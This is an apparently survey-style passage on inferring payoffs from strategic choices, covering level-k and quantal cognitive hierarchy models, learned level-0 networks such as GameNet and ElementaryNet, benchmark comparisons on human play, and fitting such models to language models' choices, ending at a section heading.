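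The example game shows how much such a rule can affect predictions. The weights used here are 0.30 for fairness, 0.15 for maxmax, 0.05 each for maxmin and max symmetric, and 0.45 for noise. They are invented but follow the order that Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated. With θ = 3, fairness and maxmax both favour T, so a level-0 Row player picks T with probability 0.90/1.35 = 0.67. Three of the rules favour L for Column, so a level-0 Column player picks L with probability 0.95/1.40 = 0.68. A level-1 Row player who expects this picks T with probability 0.80 instead of 0.62. Over the whole population, with λ = 1 and τ = 1.12, the probability of T rises from 0.65 to 0.78. About 5 of these 13 percentage points come from level-0 players' own choices, and the other 8 come from the changed beliefs of higher-level players.

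Wright and Leyton-Brown also made graded versions of the rules. For example, one scores an action by its best-case payoff, rather than only recording whether that payoff is the highest. Adding graded versions of the four rules in linear4 gave linear8, which predicted even better. In linear8, the graded best-case and worst-case payoffs had the largest weights, and uniform noise had almost no weight.

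The model placed more players at level 0 when the level-0 rule was richer. The median estimate of their share was 32% with uniform play, 37% with linear4 and 58% with linear8. Wright and Leyton-Brown take these estimates as strong evidence against the view, often held by economists, that level-0 players exist only in the minds of other players. But the estimated share depends heavily on what the analyst assumes level-0 players do.

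A level-0 rule based only on a game's strategic structure cannot capture the effect of how the game is presented. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden tested three games in which all the actions were strategically equivalent, so any such rule would have to give the same behaviour in all three. Their data showed that the level-0 action and the distribution of levels could not both be the same in all the games. Wright and Leyton-Brown note that either framing or a change in the distribution of levels could explain this result.

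### GameNet

A modeller can let a neural network learn the level-0 part from data instead of choosing rules by hand. *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior* (Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) introduced such a network, now known as GameNet. Its input is the two players' payoff tables. Each unit in the next layer is a table of the same size, and each of its cells is a weighted sum of the corresponding cells in the input tables, passed through a nonlinear function. The weights are the same for every cell, so reordering the actions does not change the prediction for each action, and one network can handle games of different sizes.

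With these units alone, a cell could depend only on the payoffs of a single outcome. GameNet therefore also computes tables that replace each entry with the maximum of its row or column, and passes them to the next layer so that the network can compare outcomes. Versions without these maxima predicted very poorly. The final tables yield action probabilities, which serve as level-0 behaviour. Further layers can add players who respond to level 0, players who respond to those players, and so on.

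On data from nine experiments, GameNet predicted new games significantly better than Poisson-QCH with linear4. This improvement was considerably larger than linear4's improvement over uniform play. But GameNet predicted best without any higher levels. Adding up to three levels of reasoning steadily improved the fit to the training data while making predictions of new games worse.

Taken at face value, this result is a problem for every model with levels, because it suggests that players don't need to reason about each other. Hartford and colleagues concluded that GameNet predicted choices in a substantially different way from earlier models. They still wanted to keep the higher levels and planned to look for better ways to prevent them from overfitting. Another possibility was that the supposed level-0 part had learned to represent reasoning about the opponent without the higher levels.

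### A definition of non-strategic behaviour

Testing that possibility requires knowing what a level-0 player must not do. The usual answer is that it must not respond to beliefs about others. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2018) explains why this is not enough. A formula that contains no term for beliefs may be equivalent to one that does, and nobody can check every formula that a learned network might represent.

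Their definition instead concerns how behaviour varies with payoffs. A behavioural model is a function that gives a player's choice probabilities in every game. It is strategic if it meets two conditions:

- *Other-responsive*: there are two games that differ only in the other players' payoffs, and the model gives different choice probabilities in them.
- *Dominance-responsive*: if one action pays more than every other by a large enough margin, whatever the opponent does, the model gives it the highest probability.

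Uniform play meets neither condition for being strategic. Maxmax payoff is dominance-responsive but does not depend on the other player's payoffs. Maxmax welfare depends on both players' payoffs, but it can pick an action that is always worse for the player than some alternative if the other player gains enough from it. None of these rules is strategic, but a level-1 player's response to an opponent who follows maxmax is strategic.

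d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026), in *ElementaryNet*, proved that GameNet's level-0 part can compute exactly that response. They wrote down weights for a network with three hidden layers. In the example game with θ = 3, their construction gives Row's choice in these steps:

1. Find the most that Column could get from each action, which is 3 for L and 1 for R.
2. Mark the action with the higher number, L.
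3. Keep Row's payoffs where Column plays L, which are 3 for T and 0 for B, and set the rest to zero.
4. Apply the logit formula with a precision of 1, which gives T a probability of 0.95.

The calculation includes a prediction of Column's choice and a noisy best response to it, so it is level-1 reasoning, although it is labeled level-0. The proof shows what GameNet can represent, not what it learned from the data. Even so, it means that GameNet's success without higher levels is not evidence against people reasoning in levels.

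### One number per outcome

ElementaryNet, the network that d'Eon and colleagues built in response, cannot represent strategic behaviour in its level-0 part. Before any other processing, it replaces the two payoffs of each outcome with a single number, the potential:

φ = c₁ × (own payoff) + c₂ × (other player's payoff).

The network learns c₁ and c₂ from the data and uses the same two values for every outcome in every game. The rest of the level-0 part works like GameNet's, including the row and column maxima, but its only input is the table of potentials.

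To reason strategically, a player has to use the opponent's payoffs to predict a choice and then use her own payoffs to respond to it. The potential mixes the two. Suppose that it is their sum. In the example game with θ = 3, the potentials are 6 and 1 in the top row and 3 and 3 in the bottom row. This game has the same potentials:

| | Column picks L | Column picks R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks T** | 5, 1 | −2, 3 |
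| **Row picks B** | 2, 1 | 0, 3 |

Here R always gives Column a higher payoff than L, so a Row player who anticipates Column's choice picks B. In the original game, the same player anticipates L and picks T. A level-0 part that receives only the sums has to make the same prediction for both games. If c₂ is zero instead, the potential preserves Row's payoffs but contains no information for predicting Column's choice.

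Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that models of this kind, which they call elementary, are non-strategic if the potential either ignores one player's payoffs or allows very different payoffs to produce the same number. Without that condition, a potential could encode both players' payoffs in one number, which later layers could decode. Any linear potential satisfies the condition. The result also holds for a weighted average of several elementary models, each with its own potential. d'Eon and colleagues used this result to prove that ElementaryNet's level-0 part cannot be written as a quantal best response to any dominance-responsive model of the opponent.

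The guarantee applies to the set of all games, so it may not hold for a particular data set. If every payoff in the data were a whole number from 0 to 99, for example, a potential equal to 100 times one payoff plus the other would preserve both payoffs. This gap is small in practice, since a network would still have to learn that potential and then decode it.

### What ElementaryNet found

d'Eon and colleagues trained both networks on 26,553 choices in 366 games from twelve experiments. They used 60% of the games for training, 20% for choosing among versions of each network and 20% for testing, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The score was the squared difference between predicted and observed choice frequencies. With Poisson-QCH's higher levels on top, the best version of ElementaryNet and the best version of GameNet did equally well, within statistical error, and both did far better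 than Poisson-QCH with uniform level-0 play. Removing the capacity for strategic reasoning from level 0 therefore cost nothing in accuracy.

They then removed the higher levels, as Hartford and colleagues had done with GameNet. This time predictions became much worse, and significantly worse than those of ordinary Poisson-QCH, which has only two parameters. This is good evidence that the higher levels capture something real about how people choose. It also suggests that the level-0 part was not using the decoding trick, since a network that could reason strategically by itself should have predicted better without the higher levels.

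Using ElementaryNet for level 0 also raised the fitted share of level-0 players to over 70%, compared with 33% when level-0 play was uniform. d'Eon and colleagues infer that most participants probably follow some fairly rich non-strategic rule, which a model with uniform level 0 has to treat as imperfect strategic play. The data are less informative about the higher levels, since replacing the Poisson distribution with freely estimated shares for up to one, two or three levels made little difference to accuracy.

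In further tests, a level-0 part whose potential used only the player's own payoffs did far worse than the full network and not much better than uniform play. Four fixed potentials (the player's own payoff, the other player's payoff, their sum and their difference) did far better than own payoffs alone, and they are enough to express all of Wright and Leyton-Brown's rules. A single potential with learned weights did better still.

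People's choices appear to depend on the other player's payoffs in a way that reasoning about that player's choice does not explain. Either people follow simple rules such as fairness, or they care about what the other player gets. If they care, then part of what these models count as level-0 behaviour is preference, and an analyst inferring rewards would rather include it in the payoffs.

### Consequences for inferring payoffs

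Uniform level-0 choices contain no information about θ, so only the choices of higher-level players are informative. Level-0 choices are informative too if level-0 players follow payoff-based rules. With the invented linear4 weights, a level-0 Row player picks T with probability 0.43 when θ is between 0 and 2, 0.67 when it is between 2 and 4, and 0.57 when it is above 4. Graded rules make the probability change smoothly with θ instead of in steps.

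The level-0 assumption can change the inferred payoff a lot. With λ = 1, τ = 1.12 and 73% of Row players choosing T, uniform level-0 play implies that θ is about 4.4. With the invented weights, two values of θ reproduce the 73% exactly, about 2.3 and about 4.3, because the predicted share of T climbs to 83% as θ approaches 4, drops to 71% when the outcome of T and L stops being the fairest, and then climbs again.

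Fairness also depends on comparing one player's payoffs with the other's. Adding ten to all of Row's payoffs doesn't change the choice probabilities in a pure logit model, but it can change which outcome is fairest. An analyst who uses a fairness rule therefore needs to know both players' payoffs on a common scale.

The level-0 rule also affects the estimates of the other parameters. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated a higher precision with linear4 and linear8 than with uniform play, perhaps only because the better level-0 rules left less behaviour to attribute to noise. With a higher precision, the same behaviour implies smaller payoff differences. *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* tested how well different models recover preferences and found that treating non-strategic behaviour as more than uniform noise was important for the estimates.

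A more flexible level-0 model is not always better for inferring rewards. If it can imitate strategic reasoning, as GameNet's can, then data from level-1 players can be fitted equally well by placing everyone at level 0 or by placing everyone at level 1 above a simpler level-0 rule, so the estimated levels are meaningless. Row's belief about Column, which the levels were supposed to supply, is then hidden in the network's weights. ElementaryNet keeps that belief in the higher levels, where the analyst can read it off, but the function that turns potentials into level-0 choices is still a black box.

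## How well the models predict human play

The accuracy of inferred payoffs depends on the behaviour model used to infer them. One way to check the model is to see how well it predicts people's choices in games with known payoffs. The test should use data held out from estimation, because a model with many parameters can fit the data used to estimate them and still predict other choices badly.

Economists rarely ran such tests before 2017. Wright and Leyton-Brown checked 1,805 citations of the papers that introduced the main behavioural models and found 24 relevant studies. Only nine compared two or more of these models, and none of the nine included quantal level-k.

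### Ten experiments, 29 models

The ten data sets contained between 400 and 2,992 choices each. In 108 of the 142 games, each player had exactly three actions. Wright and Leyton-Brown divided the games at random into ten parts, estimated each model's parameters on nine of them, and calculated the probability that the model gave to the choices in the tenth. Each part served once as the test set, and they repeated the procedure with ten different random divisions. They kept all the choices from one game in the same part, so they always tested the models on new games.

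Testing on new games changed the rankings. A model had the same rank on the test data as on the training data only 45% of the time. One eight-parameter version of quantal level-k ranked fifth on the training data and fourteenth on the test data.

A model's score is the power of ten by which it makes the test choices more probable than uniform guessing does, so a score of 110 means 10¹¹⁰ times as probable. This ratio is so large because it is a product over many choices, about 1,390 in each tenth of the data. If the score is an average over the ten parts, as the description of the procedure implies, a score of 110.5 means that the model gives a typical observed choice about 1.20 times its probability under uniform guessing. With three actions, that is 0.40 instead of 0.33.

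Wright and Leyton-Brown first compared models that have either logit noise or separate levels of reasoning. Quantal response equilibrium and noisy introspection have the noise, while the versions of level-k and cognitive hierarchy they tested have the levels. Each group predicted better on about half of the individual data sets, and the models with levels did better on the pooled data. Quantal level-k, which has both logit noise and levels, predicted the pooled data better than all of these models. On most of the individual data sets, no other model predicted significantly better than quantal level-k.

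This table shows six of their 29 variations on quantal level-k. The last column converts each score into an average per choice, as above.

| Model | Parameters | Score | Probability per choice, relative to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit noise, levels 0 and 1 only | 2 | 87.4 ± 1.0 | 1.156 |
| Quantal level-k with Poisson levels and one precision | 2 | 106.9 ± 0.3 | 1.194 |
| Original quantal level-k, levels 0 to 2 | 5 | 108.7 ± 0.6 | 1.198 |
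| Poisson-QCH | 2 | 110.5 ± 0.3 | 1.201 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, levels 0 to 7, free shares | 8 | 111.4 ± 0.4 | 1.203 |
| Quantal level-k, levels 0 to 3, free beliefs about precision | 7 | 113.5 ± 1.5 | 1.207 |

The model that stops at level 1 did far worse than the rest. It even did slightly worse than the noise-free cognitive hierarchy, which scored about 90, so in these games noise could not make up for the missing steps of reasoning. Poisson-QCH and the Poisson version of quantal level-k have the same two parameters and differ only in what players believe about others. Players expect a mix of all lower levels in Poisson-QCH and just the level below in quantal level-k. Poisson-QCH scored 3.6 points higher. Raising the top level from 3 to 7 increased the cognitive hierarchy's score by one point and did not improve level-k's.

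Poisson-QCH predicted significantly better than the original five-parameter model. The gap of 1.8 points means that a tenth of the data is about 66 times as probable under Poisson-QCH, but each choice is only 0.3% more probable on average. The larger gain is in simplicity, since Poisson-QCH has three fewer parameters.

The seven-parameter model was three points more accurate still, but Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend Poisson-QCH. The four best-scoring models all let players misjudge one another's precision, but their scores varied much more from one random division to the next, which may indicate overfitting, and their parameters are hard to interpret. Among models with six parameters or fewer, every model that was best for its size had cognitive hierarchy beliefs and players who judged one another's precision correctly. Small models have a further advantage for inferring payoffs, because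 each additional behaviour parameter must be estimated from the same choices as the payoffs.

All 29 models assume that level-0 players choose uniformly at random. A better level-0 rule improves predictions by much more than the top models here differ from one another, as d'Eon and colleagues found with ElementaryNet.

### The fitted parameters and the quarrel over the average level

Very different parameter values might fit almost as well as the best-fitting ones, so Wright and Leyton-Brown computed posterior distributions, which give each combination of values a probability in proportion to how well it explains the choices. For Poisson-QCH, the median precision was 0.20 per expected cent, and the median for the average level τ was 1.12. At that precision, a player with two actions picks the better one 55% of the time if it is worth one cent more and 88% if it is worth ten cents more.

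With a Poisson distribution, an average level of 1.12 puts a third of the players at level 0. Some earlier studies had assumed that no players were at level 0. Stahl and Wilson estimated the share at 0% in 1994 and 17% in 1995. Burchardi and Penczynski, who had access to players' written arguments, found between 20% and 42%. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated 32% with the original quantal level-k model (95% credible interval 29% to 35%), so the high figure does not depend on the Poisson distribution.

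The estimate of the share of level-0 players depends on having logit noise in the model. For a level-k model in which players above level 0 make uniformly random errors, the interval ran from 1% to 42%, because level-0 choices and random errors look the same in the data and their shares cannot be estimated separately.

Estimates of the average level disagree more. Camerer, Ho and Chong suggested τ = 1.5 for their noise-free cognitive hierarchy as a reasonable guess for new games, but later papers often cited it as an established finding. When Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted the same model to their pooled data, τ lay between 0.70 and 0.76 with more than 99% probability. The median was below 1 in eight of the ten data sets. Only Stahl and Wilson's 1994 data, the smallest set, gave a value close to 1.5.

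Wright and Leyton-Brown checked whether games with three actions bias the estimate downwards by revealing too few levels. When they used the games with more than five actions per player, the median fell to 0.22. Only four games had that many actions, so this is weak evidence that the average is as low as 0.22, but it gives no support for a downward bias.

The estimate of 1.12 comes from a different model, so it is not directly comparable to 1.5. In the noise-free model, choices that are not best responses can come only from level-0 players, who play randomly, so the estimate of τ is 0.73, which puts 48% of players at level 0. With logit noise, higher-level players can also make some of those choices, so the estimated share of level-0 players falls to 33% and τ rises to 1.12. With τ = 1.5, the share would be 22%.

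This difference affects the inferred payoffs. In the example game with uniform level-0 play, the inferred θ is about 4.4 when τ is 1.12 and about 3.4 when τ is 1.5.

### Thousands of two-by-two games

Wright and Leyton-Brown used data from experimenters who had mostly picked their games for particular strategic features. Zhu and colleagues instead generated 1,208 two-by-two games by computer, or 2,416 counting each from both players' sides. Payoffs were whole numbers of cents from 1 to 50, and each participant was paid for one randomly chosen game out of 20. The researchers left out games in which the only equilibrium is mixed and reduced the proportion in which a player has a dominant action, meaning one that is better whatever the other player does.

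Each model's score is its completeness, which is its improvement over random guessing as a percentage of a neural network's improvement. The network predicts directly from the eight payoffs what share of people choose an action.

In the preprint by Zhu and colleagues, the mean squared error was 0.0875 for random guessing, 0.0255 for a model in which everyone is a level-1 player with logit noise, and 0.0073 for the network. The level-1 model therefore closed (0.0875 − 0.0255)/(0.0875 − 0.0073), or 77%, of the gap between random guessing and the network. The same calculation with R², the proportion of variation explained, gives 78%, and averaging the two gives a completeness of 77.5%.

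The network is a demanding benchmark. Each observed share comes from only about 39 people, so even a model that knew the true probabilities would have a squared error of about 0.004. Nash equilibrium's completeness of 22% overstates how well it predicts play. In the preprint, the figure was 24% and was based only on R². Nash equilibrium's squared error was 0.1625, which is worse than random guessing.

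The table gives completeness for the main models. In the middle column, the parameters are the same for every game. In the last column, a neural network uses the payoffs to set the precision for each game, and the rest of the model is unchanged.

| Model | Same parameters in every game | Precision varies by game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Level 2 | 76.5% | 84% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5% | 80% |
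| Level 1, risk aversion | 82% | 91% |
| Level 2, risk aversion | 79% | 87% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, risk aversion | 78% | 86% |
| Level 2, risk aversion, separate belief about the other's precision | 86% | 96% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, risk aversion, separate belief | 86% | 95% |

A model with a single parameter, the precision of a level-1 player, closes more than three-quarters of the gap between random guessing and the network. Adding risk aversion raises this by a few points. The model represents risk aversion with a curve that converts money into utility, so that going from 30 to 40 cents adds less utility than going from 10 to 20.

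Letting players misjudge each other's precision improves prediction further. In the game-dependent level-2 model, players' own precision averaged 9.28, but the precision they attributed to the other player averaged 1.09. Wright and Leyton-Brown found a similar gap in quantal level-k, which may be because players actually expect a mix of levels. That explanation could also apply here, since the fixed-level models have no level-0 players for anyone to expect.

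Letting precision vary by game improved predictions the most, and players' own precision mattered more than the precision they attributed to others. When the network also set the shares of levels 0 to 3 for each game, completeness reached 97%, only one percentage point above the level-2 model with varying precision. People's depth of reasoning therefore seems to change less from game to game than their accuracy in finding a best response, or at least varying depth improves predictions little once accuracy can vary.

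### A measure of how hard a game is

The networks that set precision are hard to interpret, so Zhu and colleagues looked for features of games that would explain the networks' output. They predicted each game's fitted noise using LASSO, a form of regression that drops features with little explanatory value. The result is a complexity index that anyone can compute from a payoff table.

According to the weights in the preprint, two features matter most. A game is harder if the players' highest possible payoffs are unequal, and easier if it has an equilibrium where both players get their highest possible payoffs. The example game with θ = 3 is easy on both counts, because each player's highest payoff is 3 and both get it at the equilibrium where they play T and L.

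The other features include the variance of the player's payoffs, the number of steps of reasoning it takes to reach a stable choice, and "excess dissimilarity", which measures how much the comparison between two actions involves trade-offs. Excess dissimilarity is the average size of the gap between the two actions' payoffs across the other player's choices, minus the gap between their average payoffs. For Row in the example game, T is 3 better than B if Column picks L and 2 worse if Column picks R, so the average gap is 2.5. The actions' average payoffs are 1.5 and 1, which differ by 0.5, so the excess dissimilarity is 2. For Column it is zero, because L beats R by 2 whichever action Row picks.

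Zhu and colleagues tested the index in a preregistered follow-up with 500 new games and 1,008 participants, who reported how certain they were that each choice was their best. In games with a higher index, people took longer to decide (a correlation of 0.23) and were less certain (0.24). Their choices also responded less to differences in expected payoff, as the index predicts.

These correlations are modest, and the index accounts for only about a third of the variation in fitted precision between games. The index provides good evidence that precision varies systematically, but only partly explains why. This variation matters for inverse reward learning because precision depends on the payoffs that the analyst is trying to infer.

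### Why equilibrium and levels nearly tie

In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, quantal response equilibrium and the logit models with a fixed level score almost the same. Quantal response equilibrium matches the level-2 model both without extra features and with risk aversion and separate beliefs. Without extra features, it is one point behind the level-1 model. These results seem to conflict with Wright and Leyton-Brown, who found that models with both levels and logit noise predicted best.

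Much of the conflict arises because the studies tested different models. Each fixed-level model in Zhu and colleagues' comparison puts every player at the same level, whereas the successful 2017 models mix players of different levels, including many at level 0. Zhu and colleagues tested a mix only in combination with neural networks, so they report no score for Poisson-QCH or the original quantal level-k. Wright and Leyton-Brown also did not find that levels alone consistently beat equilibrium, since levels did better on some data sets but not on others. They claim that combining noise with a mix of levels predicts better than either alone, and no one has yet tested this on the newer data.

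Differences between the games may also explain why stopping at level 1 worsened predictions only slightly in Zhu and colleagues' games but greatly in Wright and Leyton-Brown's. If a player has a dominant action, it is the best choice whatever the player believes about the other player. Even without a dominant action, a player's belief in a two-by-two game is a single number, and the analyst can often compensate for a wrong belief by adjusting the precision. In the example game with θ = 3, quantal response equilibrium at λ = 0.56 and the level-1 model at λ = 2 both give T a probability of 73%. Such compensation is harder in games with three or more actions.

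The scoring rules differ as well, since squared error is more lenient than likelihood towards a model that gives observed actions very low probabilities.

Two models that predict play equally well can imply different payoffs. For example, if λ is 1 and 73% of Row players choose T, θ is about 4.0 under the level-1 model and about 1.4 under quantal response equilibrium.

### Unfamiliar games and repeated play

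Estimates from old experiments are most useful if they carry over to games nobody has studied. Manning and Horton (2026) set up a large test of this in *General Social Agents*. They defined 883,320 games in which two players each pick a whole number. Each player earns points, which usually depend on their own number, and may win a bonus that depends on both numbers. Manning and Horton drew 1,500 of these games at random and collected choices from 4,249 people, about three per game.

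The researchers generated their own predictions with GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024. They prompted it with descriptions of different degrees of strategic reasoning and weighted the prompts to match fewer than 200 human choices in an earlier game. On average, these simulated players gave the observed choices 1.48 times as much probability as a cognitive hierarchy did, and 1.22 times as much as uniform guessing. Together, these ratios imply that the cognitive hierarchy gave each observed choice about 17% less probability, on average, than uniform guessing did.

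That is a poor result, but Manning and Horton tested a version with no logit noise and τ = 1.5. In that version, an action that is nobody's best response gets probability only from the 22% of players at level 0. If there are ten actions, it gets 2.2%, compared with 10% under uniform guessing, so the model is penalized heavily whenever someone picks it. Poisson-QCH would give more probability to actions that are nearly as good as the best one, and would put more players at level 0. It would probably have done better, but how much better is unknown. Manning and Horton also added the cognitive hierarchy at readers' suggestion, after preregistering their other comparisons.

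Combining levels of reasoning with noise has worked well in at least one kind of sequential game, the centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game or letting a pot of money grow. Each player would rather be the one to end it. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) reports that, for every method of collecting the choices, a cognitive hierarchy with logit noise fitted them better than either a noise-free hierarchy or a quantal response equilibrium. The comparison measures fit to the data, so it is weaker evidence than a test on new games.

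Players' levels are harder to identify when they play the same game repeatedly. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) studied the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. After every round there was a 75% chance of another. In a single round, every player above level 0 defects, so round-by-round choices contain no information about depth of reasoning. Gill and Rosokha therefore had 394 students choose a strategy for the whole sequence, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move, and report what strategies they expected from others.

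The reported beliefs were essential because students at different levels can make the same choices. For example, a student may always defect because she expects others to choose strategies at random (level-1 beliefs) or because she expects them always to defect (level-2 beliefs). Using both choices and reported beliefs, Gill and Rosokha classified a substantial fraction of the students as level 1 or level 2, and level 2 became more common with experience. They did not compare their model's predictive accuracy with that of other models.

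Equilibrium models with noise are also still improving. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) introduces a version that allows players' actions to be correlated. On twelve games from an experiment by Selten and Chmura, its average divergence from observed play (zero is a perfect match) was 0.0040, compared with 0.0093 for the ordinary logit version. The comparison includes no level-k or cognitive hierarchy models, so it doesn't show which approach better predicts how experienced players play.

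### Language models as players

Researchers have begun to fit the same kinds of models to the choices of language models. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) had six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, play 15 small games for 30 rounds each. They fitted a noise-free Poisson cognitive hierarchy and estimated average levels ranging from 0.44 for Qwen-max to 1.25 for GPT-4o. Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate for people, from the same kind of model, falls inside that range.

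The similarity is less informative than it looks, because the estimates were sensitive to the set-up. Showing Qwen-max the history of play raised its average level from 0.44 to 1.23, while letting GPT-4o-mini discuss the game with a copy of itself beforehand lowered its level from 0.61 to 0.05. The estimates also depended on the behaviour model. Llama 3.1 had the highest level of the six under a level-k model but was well behind GPT-4o and Gemini under the Poisson model. A low estimated level may also reflect noise, since neither behaviour model allows mistakes to be rarer when they lose the player more payoff.

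In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people more directly, using repeated rock-paper-scissors. They took an existing data set in which 411 people played 300 rounds against simple computer opponents, and had four language models play the same opponents. They then used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs to improve them, to search for programs that predict each player's next move.

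The programs found for people predicted the language models' moves significantly worse than the language models' own programs did, and the reverse was also true. Wang and colleagues re-estimated each program's parameters for every type of player before making this comparison, so the programs differ in structure, not just in parameter values. The program for people tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked how often one move followed another, which may explain why Gemini found its opponents' patterns sooner and won more often than people did.

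In cognitive hierarchy theory, though, all the programs describe level-1 players, because none of them models the opponent as predicting the player in turn. People and language models can therefore have the same level and still form quite different beliefs. Wang and colleagues did not test quantal level-k or quantal cognitive hierarchy models, which in their usual form do not include learning from an opponent's past moves.

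*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that language models settle on a level at the start of a repeated game and keep to it, while people revise their expectations of others as they play. If so, a model fitted to people's first choices might stay accurate for longer when applied to a language model than when applied to people. For now, though, analysts inferring a language model's payoffs have no good reason to use values of λ and τ estimated from people. Developers have also replaced most of the language models in these studies since, which is another reason to estimate the parameters again.

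### The range of situations tested

The main comparisons use games in which two players see a table of payoffs and each choose once. Wright and Leyton-Brown expect similar results in games with more players, citing earlier findings that people treat such games as if they had only one opponent, but their data included no such games. They also left out a well-known set of guessing games because some of the models took too long to compute with 200 to 800 actions per player. Most of the games they included were deliberately abstract, without a story that might suggest how to play.

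The stakes were small, and the participants were often students or online workers. The choice of participants can affect how the models rank. In one of the ten data sets, Nash equilibrium with random errors did unusually well, and Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest this was because the participants were senior finance and accounting students. Zhu and colleagues caution that outside the laboratory the outcomes, the available strategies and the other side's intentions may be unclear, so a payoff table leaves out part of the problem.

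Even in the laboratory, the "known" payoffs are amounts of money, which may differ from what participants care about. Adding risk aversion improves predictions, which suggests that people do not value money in proportion to its amount. A model that ignores such differences, including any concern for the other player's earnings, can still predict well if its noise or level-0 rule compensates for them. These prediction contests would not reveal the error, because none of them tests whether a model can recover a payoff that the researchers have hidden.

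## Estimating payoffs when each player's level is hidden

Wright and Leyton-Brown knew every payoff in their games, so they estimated only the precision λ and the shares of the levels. An analyst inferring payoffs must also estimate θ from the same choices, usually without knowing any player's level. For any θ, λ and level shares f, the forward model gives πₖ(a), the probability that a level-k player picks action a. Since the analyst does not see k, the likelihood sums the probability of a player's choices over the player's possible levels, weighted by f.

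### Anonymous choices and repeated choices

The form of this sum depends on whether the data link choices to people. If the choices are anonymous, or if each person chose only once, the likelihood is

L = Π [Σ f(k)·πₖ(aᵢ)], with the product over choices i and the sum over levels k.

If the data show several choices by each person, and people keep the same level throughout, it is

L = Π {Σ f(k)·[Π πₖ(aₙᵢ)]}, with the outer product over people n and the inner product over each person's choices i.

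The choices can come from different games, as long as the games share the unknown payoffs.

Suppose θ = 3 and λ = 1 in the example game, and half of the Row players are at level 1 and half at level 2 of quantal level-k. Level-1 players pick T with probability 0.62 and level-2 players with probability 0.92. A randomly chosen player picks T with probability 0.77, so five different people all pick T with probability 0.77⁵, or 0.27. One person who plays five times picks T every time with probability 0.62⁵ = 0.09 at level 1 and 0.92⁵ = 0.65 at level 2, so the overall probability is the average, 0.37. Runs of T are more common when one person makes all the choices, because a level-2 player who picks T once will probably pick it again.

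Wright and Leyton-Brown used the formula for anonymous choices, although many of their participants played several games. This shortcut is reasonable because, if the model is right, the formula still gives the correct probability for each choice on its own, so the estimates improve as the number of people grows. But it ignores what each person's pattern of choices shows about their level, and it usually makes the estimates look more certain than they are. The formula for repeated choices assumes that people neither learn nor change level between games, which is more plausible if the experimenter gives no feedback.

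### A player's probable level

The analyst can also work out how likely a particular person is to be at each level. Let Lₖ be the probability of all of that person's choices if the person is at level k. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of level k is

r(k) = f(k)·Lₖ / Σ f(h)·L_h, with the sum over all levels h.

For the person who picked T five times, the posterior probability of level 2 is 0.65/(0.65 + 0.09), or about 0.87, up from 0.50 before any choices were observed. A single B among the five choices would have left it at 0.51, almost unchanged from the prior.

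The inference about a player's level also depends on θ. A player who chooses T five times is level 2 with probability 0.94 if θ = 1, but only 0.65 if θ = 6, because at θ = 6 level-1 players nearly always choose T too. Estimating payoffs in turn depends on the levels, so the analyst cannot sort people into levels first and estimate payoffs afterwards.

If participants also report how likely they think L is, the analyst can multiply each Lₖ by the probability that a level-k player would give that answer. In the example game, a level-1 Row player should answer 50% and a level-2 player 88%, so one answer may distinguish the levels better than five choices. Gill and Rosokha combined choices with reported beliefs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but did not use a likelihood. They assigned a student to a level if the student's beliefs and choice were both close enough to what the level predicts,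 measuring closeness by the proportion of payoff lost. They chose the tolerance that placed the most students in exactly one level.

Their method can leave people unclassified, but posterior probabilities always sum to 1 over the levels in the model. So someone who always picks T out of habit will look like a level-2 player unless the model includes a type for such people.

### The gradient

To find the θ that maximises the likelihood, it helps to know how the likelihood changes with θ. For a player at a known level, differentiating the logit formula gives

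∂log πₖ(a)/∂θ = λ·[vₖ(a) − Σ πₖ(b)·vₖ(b)], with the sum over the player's actions b.

Here vₖ(a) is the rate at which the expected payoff of action a rises with θ. As θ increases, an action becomes more likely if its expected payoff rises faster than the average across all actions, weighted by how often the player picks each one.

The expected payoff depends on θ in two ways. If s(c) is the probability that the player expects the opponent to pick action c, then

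vₖ(a) = Σ s(c)·∂u(a, c)/∂θ + Σ u(a, c)·∂s(c)/∂θ, with both sums over the opponent's actions c.

The sum on the left is the direct effect, which arises because θ is part of the player's own payoff. The sum on the right is the belief effect, which arises because θ may also change what the player expects the opponent to do.

The analyst computes the belief effect level by level, alongside the strategies. It is zero at level 0 if players choose uniformly. In quantal level-k, s is the opponent's strategy one level down, so the analyst takes ∂s/∂θ from the previous step. In quantal cognitive hierarchy, ∂s/∂θ is the average of the derivatives at all lower levels, weighted by each level's share. The same recursion gives the derivative with respect to λ. If level-0 players follow payoff-based rules, the recursion starts from the derivative of those rules. This works for graded rules but not for all-or-nothing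 ones such as maxmax.

In the example game the belief effect is zero at every level, because Column's payoffs do not depend on what Row does. It matters if Column wants to coordinate. Suppose that Column gets 3 when the players pick T and L, 2 when they pick B and R, and nothing otherwise, and that the analyst knows this. A level-3 Row player expects Column to be at level 2, and a level-2 Column player expects Row to be at level 1. When θ = 3 and λ = 1, the calculation runs as follows:

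1. A level-1 Row player picks T with probability 0.62.
2. A level-2 Column player, expecting this, picks L with probability 0.75.
3. A level-3 Row player, expecting that, picks T with probability 0.85.

Raising θ by a small amount directly increases the level-3 player's log-odds of picking T by 0.75 times that amount. It also makes level-1 Row players more likely to pick T, and therefore level-2 Column players more likely to pick L, which adds another 0.55 times that amount. An analyst who left out this belief effect would underestimate the gradient by about 40%.

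### Expectation-maximisation

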